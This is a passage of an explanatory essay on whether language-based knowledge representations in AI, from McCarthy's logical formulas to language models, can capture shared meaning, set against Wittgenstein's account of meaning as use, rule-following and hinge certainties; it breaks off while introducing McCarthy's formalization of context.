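# Can Language-Based Representations Capture Socially Shared Meaning and Belief in AI Systems?

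## Two ways of putting meaning and belief into a machine

Knowledge representation is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) that studies how a machine can hold information about the world in a form it can use. Since the 1950s researchers have mostly chosen forms that resemble language. Some write facts as sentences in a logical notation and give the machine rules for deriving further sentences. Others adjust the many numbers in a program until it predicts large amounts of ordinary text well. Both methods produce language-based representations, which encode knowledge or belief in sentences, formulas or patterns learned from text.

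People in conversation rely on knowledge they never state, such as which sense of a word fits the occasion, what the other person takes for granted and what would count as a sensible reply. Philosophers who draw on the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) hold that words and beliefs get their content from such shared activities, and many of them doubt that a machine's representations can capture that content.

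### Facts as formulas

A knowledge base is a collection of sentences in a formal language that a program treats as true. Each sentence expresses a proposition, which can be true or false and stays the same under translation. For example, "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition in English and German (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Belief*, 2006).

The usual notation is first-order logic, which has names for things, symbols for properties and relations, and signs for "and", "not", "if … then" and "every". In it the English sentence "The desk is at home" becomes

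at(desk, home)

and "I am at the desk" becomes at(I, desk). A third formula gives a general rule:

∀x ∀y ∀z ((at(x, y) ∧ at(y, z)) → at(x, z))

Here ∀x means "for every x", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". Under this rule, whatever is at a place is also at any place that contains it. With "I" for x, "desk" for y and "home" for z, the program can derive at(I, home), a fact that nobody typed in. The derivation depends only on the shapes of the formulas. If a programmer replaced "at" with "zork" throughout, the program would go through the same steps.

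The example comes from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1959) proposed an "advice taker", a program that people could improve by telling it things. In his test problem, a man is sitting at his desk at home, his car is also at home, and he wants to get to the airport. The solution is to walk to the car and drive. Lifschitz, McCain and colleagues, in *Getting to the Airport*, call this the oldest planning problem in AI. McCarthy defined a program as having common sense if it deduces for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it already knows and what people tell it. He preferred statements to commands because statements have logical consequences, their order matters little, and the person who adds one needs to know little about what the program already contains.

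The discussion printed with the paper shows how a formula and an English sentence can differ in meaning. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and early researcher in machine translation, objected that the rule for "at" is false. If "at" means "in the immediate neighbourhood of", a chain of neighbours would put everything next to everything else. McCarthy replied that he had not tried to formalise the English word and had used the symbol as a convenient label for the relation between a place and a part of that place. The reply is fair, but under it the formula means what its author stipulates, and a person who knows both English and the stipulation has to match the two.

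### From Leibniz to the *Tractatus*

The hope of reducing reasoning to calculation with signs is much older than computers. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716) planned a "universal characteristic", a system of written signs, modelled on algebra, that would stand directly for ideas. According to Louis Couturat, in *The Logic of Leibniz* (English translation 2012), simple ideas were to have simple signs, and the sign for a complex idea was to show which simpler ideas made it up and how they were combined. Leibniz also admired binary numerals because their rules let people prove that three times three is nine, which users of decimal numerals have to accept as a fact. He blamed the endless disputes of the schools on the ambiguity of ordinary words. He thought that if each sign had one fixed sense, a fallacy would show up as a mistake in calculation, and two people who disagreed could take up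 their pens and say "Let us calculate!"

Leibniz tied his characteristic to an encyclopedia of all human knowledge because he never thought that notation alone would be enough. Couturat describes the encyclopedia as beginning with definitions of the simplest terms and proceeding in logical order.

Gottlob Frege, from 1879, and Bertrand Russell after him developed notations strict enough to carry out part of this plan, chiefly for mathematics. Russell's student Wittgenstein (1922), in *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, explained how such a notation could be about the world. He held that a proposition is a picture of reality. In a fully analysed sentence, each name stands for an object, and the arrangement of the names shows how the objects might be arranged. Such a picture can be right or wrong, and one can only tell which by comparing it with the world. To understand a sentence is to know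 what is the case if it is true, and a person can know that without knowing whether it is true. Wittgenstein compared the sentence to a musical score, which looks nothing like a symphony but shares its structure, since a general rule lets a musician get from one to the other.

According to the *Tractatus*, ordinary language hides this structure. The word "is" can attach a property to a thing, state that two things are identical, or state that something exists. In "Green is green", where the first word is a person's name, the two greens are different symbols that look alike. Wittgenstein proposed a notation that never uses the same sign for different symbols, and he considered the logic of Frege and Russell an imperfect version of it.

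That remedy is incomplete. A strict notation would have two signs for the English word "pen", say pen₁ for the writing instrument and pen₂ for a small child's play enclosure. Each sign is unambiguous, but someone must first read the English and choose between them, and the notation doesn't help with that choice. Wittgenstein saw part of this problem even in 1922, when he wrote that to recognise the symbol in the sign one must consider how people use it, and that the silent adjustments on which everyday language depends are "enormously complicated". He later gave up the picture theory and put use at the centre of his account.

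AI inherited the earlier view. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who by 1956 had a computer proving theorems in elementary logic, hypothesized that a system for manipulating symbols by formal rules has everything general intelligence requires, and they traced the idea to Frege, Russell and Whitehead. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that Newell and Simon had turned the vision of the *Tractatus* into an empirical claim and built a research programme on it. The brothers opposed that programme, and this account of its origins suits their case. An engineer can use logic for convenience without holding any view about atomic facts. Still, McCarthy granted in the 1959 discussion that his proposal rested on unstated philosophical assumptions, and he remarked that anyone who programs a computer to learn builds a sort of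 theory of knowledge into it.

### Belief as a stored sentence

Philosophers use the word "belief" broadly. Anyone who takes something to be true believes it, whether or not they are thinking about it, and most beliefs are mundane, such as the belief that there is a mug on the desk. On this account, belief is an attitude to a proposition. People can have different attitudes to the same proposition, as when one person hopes that it will rain, another fears it, and a third believes it.

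Knowledge bases suggest a simple account of belief. Haas (1983) observed in *The Syntactic Theory of Belief and Knowledge* that to write a program that believes that snow is white, one devises a notation, writes an expression such as "(white snow)", and adds it to the collection that represents the program's beliefs. Haas proposed treating this practice as a general theory of belief, in which an agent's beliefs are sentences of logic stored in its head. The theory closely resembles the philosopher Jerry Fodor's hypothesis that people think in an inner "language of thought". Philosophers half-jokingly describe a belief as a sentence in the "belief box".

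On the account given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a stored sentence counts as a belief only if it plays the right role in the system. A robot might have the sentence "the chemical formula for water is H₂O" in its memory and never retrieve it. For the sentence to be a belief, the robot must draw on it when somebody asks what water consists of, and when it makes inferences and plans. The "belief box" is a metaphor for this role. A sentence that the system merely supposes or imagines would play a different one.

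Requiring beliefs to be stored is also too strict, because people believe countless things they have never thought about. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, give the example that Ronald McDonald was not president of the United States. Such beliefs are tacit, meaning that a person can easily derive them from stored ones. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, reported that the standard view in AI also allowed for this, since a machine knows a fact if it encodes the sentence or if the sentence follows from others it encodes. Taken strictly, this implies that students who accept the axioms of set theory believe every theorem. Haas therefore counted as beliefs only what an agent has actually inferred.

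Brian Cantwell Smith stated the assumption behind all these versions in his 1982 dissertation. As quoted in Rapaport's *The Knowledge-Representation Hypothesis* (2004), it holds that any process that reasons intelligently about the world contains structures "of a roughly linguistic sort" that represent its knowledge and beliefs, and that an inner process works on these structures according to their form, not their meaning. Dispositionalists, a rival school, care little about inner structures. If a visitor from space became a tax lawyer and football fan and behaved in every way as people do, they would say that the visitor has beliefs, whatever is inside its head.

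### Patterns learned from text

In a logic course, the meaning of "dog" is the symbol DOG, which has no content until someone adds a formula such as ∀x (DOG(x) → MAMMAL(x)). Inkpen's lecture *Vector Semantics & Embeddings* (2021) opens with this unhelpful answer, then turns to one based on the contexts in which words occur. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, which linguists call the distributional hypothesis. For example, "oculist" and "eye-doctor" both occur near "eye" and "examined" (Chinese University of Hong Kong, *Vector Semantics and Embeddings*, 2022).

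A language model is a neural network, a large web of adjustable numbers, that learns to predict text. The numbers carry no information at first. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training procedure then shifts the numbers slightly so that the actual next word would have had a higher probability, and repeats this over an enormous body of writing. Each word has its own list of numbers, called a vector or embedding. Because "oculist" and "eye-doctor" call for nearly the same predictions, their vectors become similar. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2021) describes a forerunner of this method that trained a classifier only to judge whether one word was likely to appear near another, and kept the resulting vectors. Present models compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word from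 the text around it, so "pen" has different vectors next to "ink" and next to "toddler". Developers usually train the models further on human judgements and on particular tasks.

Nobody writes facts into a language model, and no line in it states that a toy box is larger than a writing pen. If its output reflects that fact, the reason is millions of small regularities in how people write about boxes and pens.

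The statistical approach is about as old as the logical one. Frank Rosenblatt had trained a simple neural network to classify patterns by 1956, but by 1970, as Dreyfus and Dreyfus recount, such work had shrunk to a few poorly funded efforts. The statistical approach has since overtaken the logical one. In the August 2026 edition of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, the standard one in the field, the first volume is called "Large Language Models", and logical representations of sentence meaning have moved to an online appendix. This change also matters for theories of belief. Older writers attributed beliefs to machines only if they thought that having a belief was just a matter of behaving in the right ways. Mandelbaum and Ballarini think that language models might now qualify under a wider range of theories, if their internal representations are complex enough.

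### The box in the pen

One short sentence shows a problem that both kinds of representation face. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) imagined a story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen." Suppose that "pen" can mean only a writing instrument or a children's enclosure. Every competent reader immediately picks the enclosure. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program would enable a computer to do so.

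The obvious suggestion was to look at the neighbouring words. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum did much to start research on machine translation, had reasoned that seeing enough words on either side of an ambiguous word makes its meaning clear, since a reader of the whole book is in no doubt. Bar-Hillel answered that this works for intelligent readers, who use more than the words on the page. The word "toy" in the story might lead even a crude word-counting program to the right answer, and Dreyfus, in *Why we do not have to worry about speaking the language of the computer*, later rewrote the story to rule this out. Bar-Hillel also compared "The pen was in the inkstand", where the pen is for writing, with "The inkstand was in the pen", where it is a playpen. Both sentences contain the same words, so a method that looks only at which words are nearby must give the same answer for both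 and get one wrong.

What readers have and the method lacks is knowledge of things. An inkstand is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen, and so is a toy box. A knowledge-based program, according to *Learning Probabilistic Models of Word Sense Disambiguation* (2007), would need those two facts about toy boxes and some mechanism for drawing inferences from them. The mechanism might use a rule that whatever is in a thing is smaller than it:

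∀x ∀y (in(x, y) → smaller(x, y))

A toy box is not smaller than a writing pen, so it is not inside one, which leaves the playpen. Knowing what the objects are for supports the same reading, because people expect to find toys in a playpen. A container is usually larger than its contents, but a tall flower can stand in a shorter vase. Bar-Hillel limited the inference to "ordinary circumstances" and noted that the passage might come from a fairy tale or a dream. The reader has to judge whether the circumstances are ordinary, and cannot do that from facts about sizes.

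Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually asked why one could not give the machine this knowledge. He replied that it would then need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, an idea he called chimerical. The facts people know are in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People don't keep all these facts in memory but infer them when needed. McCarthy agreed, and had left facts such as "it is possible to drive from my home to the airport" out of his premises because there would be one for every pair of places in the county. The two men disagreed about the next step, finding the few facts that bear on a given problem. Bar-Hillel did not believe that any program could sort all the facts in the universe into relevant and irrelevant ones. McCarthy thought that the real conceptual difficulties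 were already present in his small example, and that whoever solved them there could easily enlarge it.

Bar-Hillel's forecast was wrong. Language models now routinely translate passages like this one correctly, although nobody compiled the encyclopedia. But he was right that readers use what they know about boxes, children and ordinary life to settle the sense of "pen". Whether a machine can have that knowledge, and in what form, is still an open question.

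There are four main positions on that question. McCarthy and others in the logical tradition hold that formulas can represent an utterance's context as well as its content, so that a program can reason about which circumstances hold. Dreyfus holds that the shared background consists of skills and habits, which no list of facts can capture, however long. Defenders of language models reply that nobody needs to write the background down, because the patterns of use in a large enough body of text already contain it. Their critics answer that even an accurate model of how people talk does not take part in the practice, because taking part means that others can challenge a speaker's claims and hold the speaker to them.

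## Wittgenstein's account of meaning as shared use

Wittgenstein returned to philosophy in 1929, and in the 1945 preface to *Philosophical Investigations* he wrote that he had since found "grave mistakes" in the *Tractatus*. The *Investigations*, published two years after his death, gives a different account of language (Wittgenstein, 1953). It consists of nearly 700 numbered remarks, most of them short, which he described as an album of sketches. In many of them an imagined opponent objects and Wittgenstein answers, often with a question of his own. It is sometimes hard to tell which voice is speaking, and readers have drawn incompatible theories from the same few lines.

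### The builders

*Philosophical Investigations* opens with a passage in which Augustine recalls how he learned to talk. Adults named a thing and moved towards it, and he gathered that the sound belonged to the thing. Wittgenstein finds in this passage a general picture of language, in which each word names an object and a sentence combines names. His earlier *Tractatus* contained a refined version of that picture. In the *Investigations* he tests the general picture on small invented cases.

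In §1 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, a customer sends a shopkeeper a slip marked "five red apples". The shopkeeper opens the drawer marked "apples", looks up "red" in a table to find a colour sample, then counts to five, taking out an apple that matches the sample at each number. The shopkeeper can do this without being able to say which object "five" stands for.

In §2 Wittgenstein invents a language that Augustine's account does fit. A builder works with blocks, pillars, slabs and beams. He calls out one of these four words, and an assistant brings the stone he has learned to bring at that call. Wittgenstein supposes that this is a complete language, perhaps the only one a tribe has. The tribe's children would learn it by training, in which a teacher points to a slab, says "slab", and gets them to fetch one. Pointing alone does not determine what they learn, because the same gesture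 with different training would lead to a different understanding. Wittgenstein compares this to connecting a rod and a lever, which sets up a brake only if the rest of the mechanism is there. Apart from that mechanism, the lever isn't even a lever.

He calls the builders' activity a language-game, a term he uses for any whole made up of language and the actions that go with it. He enlarges the game in §8, where the builder says "d, slab, there" while holding up a colour sample and pointing. The assistant recites the alphabet as far as "d", takes one slab of the sample's colour for each letter, and carries the slabs to the spot. Wittgenstein allows that one could say "slab" signifies a kind of stone, "d" a number and "there" a place, but he thinks this way of talking hides how little the three words have in common. He compares words to the handles in a locomotive cabin, which look alike even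 though one opens a valve by degrees and another has only two positions, on and off.

One expression can also have several uses. In §21 an assistant says "Five slabs" to report how many are in a pile, and a builder says "Five slabs" to order them. The tone of voice might be the same, but one is a report and the other an order because of the part the words play in the language-game. A note beside §22 describes a picture of a boxer in a certain stance, which someone could use to show a person how to stand, how not to stand, or how a particular man once stood. A formula such as at(desk, home) could likewise record where the desk is, state where the movers should put it, or describe a scene in a story. The difference lies in what the program and the people around it do with the formula.

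Wittgenstein's list of language-games in §23 includes giving and obeying orders, reporting an event, testing a hypothesis, making up a story, guessing riddles, telling a joke, translating, thanking, cursing, greeting and praying. He says there are countless others, and that new ones appear as old ones die out. Speaking a language, he writes, is part of an activity, or of a "form of life". He invites readers to compare this variety with what logicians have said about language, including what he said himself in the *Tractatus*. McCarthy's advice taker worked with statements, and other kinds of sentence can be reworded as statements, for example by writing "I want to know whether it is raining" for "Is it raining?" In §24, Wittgenstein denies that this rewording brings asking any closer to stating.

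### Meaning as use

In §43 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein writes that "the meaning of a word is its use in the language". He limits this to "a large class of cases" in which people employ the word "meaning", "though not for all", but people often quote the line as a definition without the limit. He does not list the exceptions, and adds only that one sometimes explains the meaning of a name by pointing to its bearer.

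The remark comes from an argument about names. If a name meant the object it stands for, it would lose its meaning when the object ceased to exist, and "Mr. N. N. is dead" would be nonsense. In §41 a builder signals to his assistant for a tool by its name, "N", without knowing that the tool has broken. Whether "N" still has a meaning depends on what the two men do. If the assistant does not know how to respond, the name has lost its use. If they have a convention that he shakes his head when a tool is broken, "N" keeps a place in the language-game although nothing corresponds to it.

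Pointing cannot supply meaning by itself either. In §28 someone points to two nuts and says, "That is called 'two'." The learner may suppose that "two" is a name for this group of nuts. The teacher can say, "This number is called 'two'," but that helps only a learner who knows what a number is. Similarly, "This is the king" explains a chess piece only to somebody who knows what a piece in a game is. People have to know a good deal about how a certain kind of word is used before anyone can tell them what a particular word of that kind means.

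The use of a word includes the difference between using it correctly and incorrectly, not just how often people say it and which words appear with it. In §54 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein remarks that an observer can recognise the mistakes of people playing a game from their behaviour, just as someone who doesn't know a language can notice a speaker correcting a slip of the tongue.

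De Queiroz (2025), in *Meaning as Use, Application, Employment, Purpose, Usefulness*, traced the German words for use and purpose through Wittgenstein's unpublished papers and found them as early as the notebooks of 1914. In a manuscript of 1946, Wittgenstein asks himself whether he is a pragmatist. He answers that he is not, since he holds that a sentence's use gives it its particular sense, not that its usefulness makes it true.

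### Family resemblance

In §65 the opponent complains that Wittgenstein has talked about all sorts of language-games without saying what makes them all language. He accepts the charge, replies that they have no one thing in common, and offers the word "game" as a comparison. Chess has a winner and a loser, but a child throwing a ball against a wall does not compete with anyone. Patience has one player. Chess and tennis take different kinds of skill, and ring-a-ring-a-roses takes hardly any. Similarities appear and disappear from one group of games to another. He calls these similarities "family resemblances", because the members of a family share build, eye colour and gait in the same overlapping way. He also compares such a concept to a thread, which is strong because its fibres overlap, although no single fibre runs the whole length.

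Frege compared a concept to an area and held that an area with vague boundaries is not an area at all. Wittgenstein answers in §71 that the instruction "Stand roughly there" works when someone says it in a city square with a wave of the hand. Anyone may draw a sharp boundary for a special purpose, such as by defining a pace as 75 centimetres, but people measured in paces before that. People don't carry an unstated definition in their heads either. For example, a parent who says "Show the children a game" and finds them gambling with dice can truthfully say "I didn't mean that sort of game", even if the parent hadn't thought of dice when making the request.

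A person who writes a formal definition of "game" for a knowledge base is drawing a sharp boundary around a blurred concept. In §§76–77, Wittgenstein compares this to drawing a sharp rectangle to correspond to a blurred one. Several sharp rectangles would fit equally well, and if the colours merge without any outline, one might as well draw a circle or a heart. The sharp concept is related to the ordinary one and may suit a particular job better, but it isn't what speakers had in mind all along. If someone discovered a feature that all games share, the example would fail, but it would still be true that people can use the word correctly without knowing of such a feature.

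### The pupil who adds two

Arithmetic looks like a harder case for this account, because its concepts have no blurred edges. The order "add 2" seems to settle every step. In §185 a teacher trains a pupil to write down series of numbers in response to orders of the form "+n", and tests him on numbers up to 1000. When asked to continue "+2" beyond 1000, the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher protests, and the pupil replies that he went on in the same way.

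A pupil told to add 2 is expected to write 2k at each step k. The pupil does so up to step 500, then writes 1000 + 4(k − 500). This is not carelessness, since the two series agree on every case in the lessons. Wittgenstein suggests that the pupil may naturally understand the order as others would understand an instruction to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000 and 6 up to 3000. He compares the pupil to a person who responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist.

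The pupil is wrong, and the remarks that follow examine what makes him wrong. The examples alone do not make him wrong, because his series fits them too, and with more examples the two series would only diverge later. A fuller statement of the rule does not help either, because each explanation consists of more signs, which a learner may again take in an unexpected way. In §86 the builders use a table that pairs written words with pictures of stones. People normally read such a table straight across, but someone could also read it diagonally. A diagram of arrows could be added to show which way is meant, but someone could then ask how to read the arrows.

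A signpost has the same problem, since nothing on it states that walkers should follow the pointed end. For more than half a century, the conclusion in the English text of §85 was that a signpost leaves no room for doubt. But Wittgenstein had struck out one letter in a typescript, which changes the German sentence to mean that a signpost does leave room for doubt, and the 2009 edition adopted the change.

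Wittgenstein agrees that one can say the teacher meant the pupil to write 1002 after 1000, but he denies that this intention was a mental act that took every step in advance. The teacher did not think of that step when giving the order, nor of writing 100,036 after 100,034, and there are infinitely many such steps. "I meant 1002" amounts to something like "If you had asked me, I would have said 1002", which he compares to "If he had fallen into the water then, I should have jumped in".

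Another suggestion is that the correct answer is whatever a mechanism in the teacher's brain, something like an adding machine, would produce. In §193 Wittgenstein points out that the parts of real machines bend, break and melt. People who work out a machine's movement from a drawing ignore these possibilities, so they are using the drawing as a standard for how the machine ought to move. In *The Human Form of Life*, Williams reads the passage as one about computing machines, which also make mistakes and need debugging. Because a physical machine can malfunction, its output cannot establish which answer is correct.

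Wittgenstein states the resulting paradox in §201. If an interpretation can make any course of action accord with a rule, then an interpretation can also make it conflict with the rule, and it no longer makes sense to speak of either. He replies that this rests on a misunderstanding, because "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation". This grasp shows in what we call obeying the rule and going against it in actual cases. A person goes by a signpost only because there is a regular use of signposts, a custom. In §202 he adds that obeying a rule is a practice, and that thinking one is obeying a rule is not the same as obeying it.

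The teacher brings the pupil into the practice with examples, encouragement, disapproval and repetition, and has no deeper explanation to give. If asked to justify each step, the teacher soon runs out of reasons and can only say, "This is simply what I do." On this account, 1004 is wrong after 1000 because of how people have learned to count in twos and how they teach, check and correct one another, and nothing further guarantees the practice.

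In §241, Wittgenstein's imagined opponent objects that, on this account, human agreement decides what is true. Wittgenstein answers that people agree in the language they use, which is "not agreement in opinions but in form of life". For example, two carpenters can disagree about the length of a table because repeated measurements of it mostly give the same result. If the results varied at random, nobody would call the procedure measuring. But the carpenters' opinions don't determine the table's length, even when they agree.

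### Kripke and his critics

Does such a practice need more than one person? In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke treated the paradox of §201 as the central problem of the book and gave it a new example. Suppose that a woman has never added a number as large as 57. She works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a function that Kripke calls "quus":

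x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has done agrees with both functions. She may recall learning to count two heaps together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. Her dispositions do not settle which function she meant, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, and because how she would answer does not establish how she should. Kripke concluded that no fact about the woman on her own makes it true that she meant plus. Other people are still entitled to say that she means addition if her answers agree with theirs often enough, and they stop relying on her sums if they don't. On this reading, a person considered in isolation cannot follow a rule, because it is the community that checks whether her answers are correct.

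Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker replied in *Scepticism, Rules and Language* (1984) that Kripke had attributed to Wittgenstein a problem that Wittgenstein dismisses within a few lines. They argued that the paradox arises only for those who assume that grasping a rule always means interpreting it. On their view, a rule and its correct applications are connected by definition. Someone who does not see that 1002 follows 1000 has not understood "add 2", so no community is needed to connect the rule to its applications. They held that Wittgenstein meant by "practice" a regular activity as opposed to a single occurrence, and that a person living alone could have one.

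The text supports Baker and Hacker on the paradox, since Wittgenstein plainly calls it a misunderstanding. Kripke presented the argument only as it struck him and did not claim that Wittgenstein would accept it in that form. The text is less clear about whether a solitary person can follow a rule. In §199 Wittgenstein denies that obeying a rule could be something only one man does, and does only once in his life, which leaves open whether one man could do it many times. The word "institutions" in the same remark suggests a group. But §243 describes people who speak only in monologue, and an explorer might succeed in translating what they say. Beran (2026) notes in *Alone Together* that the manuscripts also discuss solitary speakers like Robinson Crusoe, and that most of these passages never reached the book.

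Philosophers now apply this dispute to language models. If Kripke is right, a machine can mean something by a word only if a community treats it as a speaker and can accept or reject its answers. If Baker and Hacker are right, a machine without a community might still mean something by a word, depending on whether it has a technique that it can apply, check and correct.

### A language for one speaker

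From §243 onwards, Wittgenstein applies the same distinction, between being right and seeming right, to words for sensations. He asks whether there could be a private language, whose words refer to what only the speaker can know, so that nobody else could understand them. Ordinary talk about pain is not private in this sense. When a child hurts himself and cries, adults teach him exclamations and later sentences, which take the place of the crying.

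In §258 Wittgenstein imagines someone who wants to keep a diary about a certain sensation and writes "S" in a calendar on every day it occurs. The diarist cannot define "S" and can only concentrate on the sensation and try to memorize its connection with the sign. When he next writes "S", he has only his impression that the sensation is the same, so whatever seems right to him will be right. Wittgenstein concludes that there is no such thing as being right here. Checking one memory against another doesn't help if neither can be tested independently, just as buying several copies of the morning paper doesn't help to confirm that its reports are true.

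In §293 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein compares pain to a "beetle" that each person keeps in a box that no one else can look into. The boxes might contain different things, or nothing, and the word "beetle" could still have a use among these people. In that case, it would not be the name of the thing in the box. Wittgenstein rejects the idea that "pain" labels an object that each speaker inspects alone, but he does not deny that people have pains.

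Some interpreters think Wittgenstein meant to prove that a private language is impossible. On Beran's more modest reading, anyone can keep a private diary of sensations, but the diary is not a language and cannot be the foundation of the language people actually speak, including its words for sensations. On both readings, a person who denies that a machine can mean anything by "pain" needs a reason other than the absence of a private object behind the word. Wittgenstein offers one in §281, where he says that we can ascribe sensations only to living human beings and to what behaves like them.

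### Certainties that stand fast

Children's training leaves them certain of many things that nobody has proved to them. Wittgenstein (1969) examined these certainties in *On Certainty*, a set of unrevised notes from the last year and a half of his life. He was responding to the philosopher G. E. Moore, who had claimed to know for sure that "Here is one hand" and that the earth existed long before his birth.

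Wittgenstein agreed with Moore that nobody can seriously doubt such things, but he thought Moore was wrong to say that he knew them. Wright (2004) explains in *Hinge Propositions and the Serenity Prayer* that knowledge is an achievement that rests on a completed enquiry, while other propositions "stand fast" without any such scrutiny. A person is as sure of having two hands before looking as afterwards, so looking adds no evidence. Moyal-Sharrock, in *Animal in Epistemology*, gives "I have a body" and "Human beings are born and die" as further examples. Wittgenstein compared these certainties to hinges, which must stay put for a door to turn, and commentators call them hinge propositions.

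These certainties are hard to list, partly because nobody learns them as statements. A historian who checks the date of a battle takes it for granted that the earth existed at the time, though no teacher ever said so. Wittgenstein writes that he can discover such propositions afterwards, like the axis around which a body rotates. Nothing outside holds the axis in place, and the movement around it makes it the axis. A list of these certainties would have no obvious end, and might include that a severed arm will not grow again, or that my body has never vanished and reappeared after an interval. Bar-Hillel's endless facts about the eight chairs all follow from one fact that a program could store, but these certainties do not follow from anything more certain. People hold on to them as a "nest of propositions", in which each supports the others.

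The list would also go out of date. Wittgenstein compares the arrangement to a river, where the water moves over the bed but the bed can also shift. He thought it as certain as anything that he had never been on the moon, and that people who believed such trips possible were wrong. His notes were published in 1969, the year people first walked there. Circumstances also matter. "I have two hands" is pointless to say over breakfast but may be important news from a patient who wakes up after an accident.

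*Wittgenstein on Knowledge and Certainty* (Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard, 2024) sets out the main disagreement about these notes. On one reading, hinges are not propositions, and people do not know them. Other readings treat hinges as propositions, or as things that people in some sense know. If hinges are propositions, a knowledge base meant to give a machine common sense could in principle contain each one, and the difficulty is to find them all. If they are not, the sentence "I have a body" only describes a certainty that people show in how they sit, reach and walk, and a program does not gain that certainty by storing the sentence.

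### What a form of life is

Wittgenstein traces agreement in language back to agreement in form of life, but he uses the phrase "form of life" only a few times and never defines it. In a book that Williams reviews, Anna Boncompagni sorts interpretations of the phrase by three questions. The first is whether a form of life is natural, meaning what humans do because of their biology, or cultural. The second is whether there is one human form of life or many. The third is whether we learn about forms of life by observing actual societies, as anthropologists do, or whether the phrase refers to the conditions that make meaning possible at all.

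Boncompagni proposes that philosophers use the phrase "form of life" like a flashlight, to direct attention to the activities that surround speech, and not to name a thing. Williams objects that a phrase with no content of its own could not direct anyone's attention, and that the proposal would leave open the hard question of how speech that has right and wrong uses fits together with animal behaviour. Williams argues that bodily skill and language are inseparable. Measuring with a metre stick, for example, requires a stick that does not stretch, hands that can lay it along an edge, eyes that guide the hands, and a purpose such as tailoring or building. Although human beings live in many different cultures, Williams holds that in the deeper sense there is only one human form of life, because language runs through every part of it.

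These few passages cannot settle the matter, but they count against any view that leaves out either the body or culture. Children in Wittgenstein's examples cry, grasp and follow a pointing finger before they can talk, and what they then learn varies from one people to another. If the body is essential, a program without one lacks something that talk of lengths and pains depends on. If meaning depends mostly on culture, a machine might acquire much of that culture through training, as children do.

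### Logic as one language-game among many

Wittgenstein's account treats formal notations as part of language. In §18 he compares language to an old city, with a maze of little streets and squares surrounded by newer suburbs of straight streets and uniform houses. He counts the symbolism of chemistry and the notation of calculus among these suburbs. On this account, such notations are useful for certain purposes, but ordinary language was not incomplete without them, and they are not a hidden structure beneath it.

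The *Tractatus* assumed that each sentence has a hidden structure, which a complete analysis would reveal. In §60 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein tests this idea on "My broom is in the corner". One might say this sentence is really about a broomstick and a brush fixed into it. But a person who asks for "the broomstick and the brush which is fitted on to it" gets the same broom and puzzles the listener. The longer sentence has its own use, but it does not reveal what the shorter one meant. In §107 he writes that the exactness logicians expected to find beneath everyday speech was a requirement they brought to the investigation, not a result of it.

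Wittgenstein therefore rejects the view that everyday speech is a rough approximation to a logical language. Philosophers may compare the use of words with a calculus that has fixed rules, but according to §81 they cannot say that someone who uses language *must* be playing such a game. They can learn from where the comparison fails as well as from where it holds. In an unpublished remark that de Queiroz quotes, Wittgenstein insists that a logician should always think of a real example to which a calculus applies. He and Russell had both treated the available examples as less than ideal and waited for better ones. He now writes that if one can use the calculus at all, then that is its ideal use.

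McCarthy's rule for "at" passes this test, since people can check what the program derives about the trip to the airport against what a traveller would do. It fails only as an account of the English word, which was Bar-Hillel's complaint. Wittgenstein's remarks on rules also apply to the program's notation. When the program derives at(I, home), its circuits carry out the step, but people who have learned to use the symbols judge it correct, and they would repair the machine if it printed something else. Adding formulas does not remove the need for a shared practice, since somebody must still be able to tell whether the program applies them correctly.

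Formal notations can still be useful on this account. In §132, Wittgenstein calls it "perfectly possible" to reform language for particular practical purposes, and in §124 he says that philosophy leaves mathematics as it is. De Queiroz, a computer scientist, bases a formal semantics of predicate logic on Wittgenstein's remarks on use. In this semantics, the meaning of a formula depends on the moves that two players may make with it in a dialogue.

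Wittgenstein does not prove that machines cannot use words. In §360 he denies that "a machine cannot think" is an empirical claim about machines, because people say only of a human being, and of what is like one, that it thinks. He does not say how alike the two must be, or in what ways. His other examples suggest that circumstances matter a great deal. In §200 two members of a tribe that has no games sit at a board and go through the moves of chess, and an outsider would be inclined to say that they are playing. If they instead yelled and stamped in a pattern that could be translated into chess moves, it would be far less clear that they were playing a game. A machine that fetched a slab whenever the builder called for one would raise the same doubt, and Wittgenstein gives no rule for settling it.

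## The view that logic can represent context

Wittgenstein's builders use "Five slabs" both to give a report and to give an order, and a listener cannot tell which from the words alone. McCarthy accepted that an expression can mean different things on different occasions, and concluded that a program needs formulas about the occasion as well as the world.

### Two men called Holmes

McCarthy (1993), in *Notes on Formalizing Context*, treated a context as an object that a formula can name, just as it can name a desk. His basic relation is

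ist(c, p)

which means that the proposition p is true in the context c. Two of his examples share a name:

ist(context-of("Sherlock Holmes stories"), "Holmes is a detective")

ist(context-of("U.S. legal history"), "Holmes is a Supreme Court Justice")

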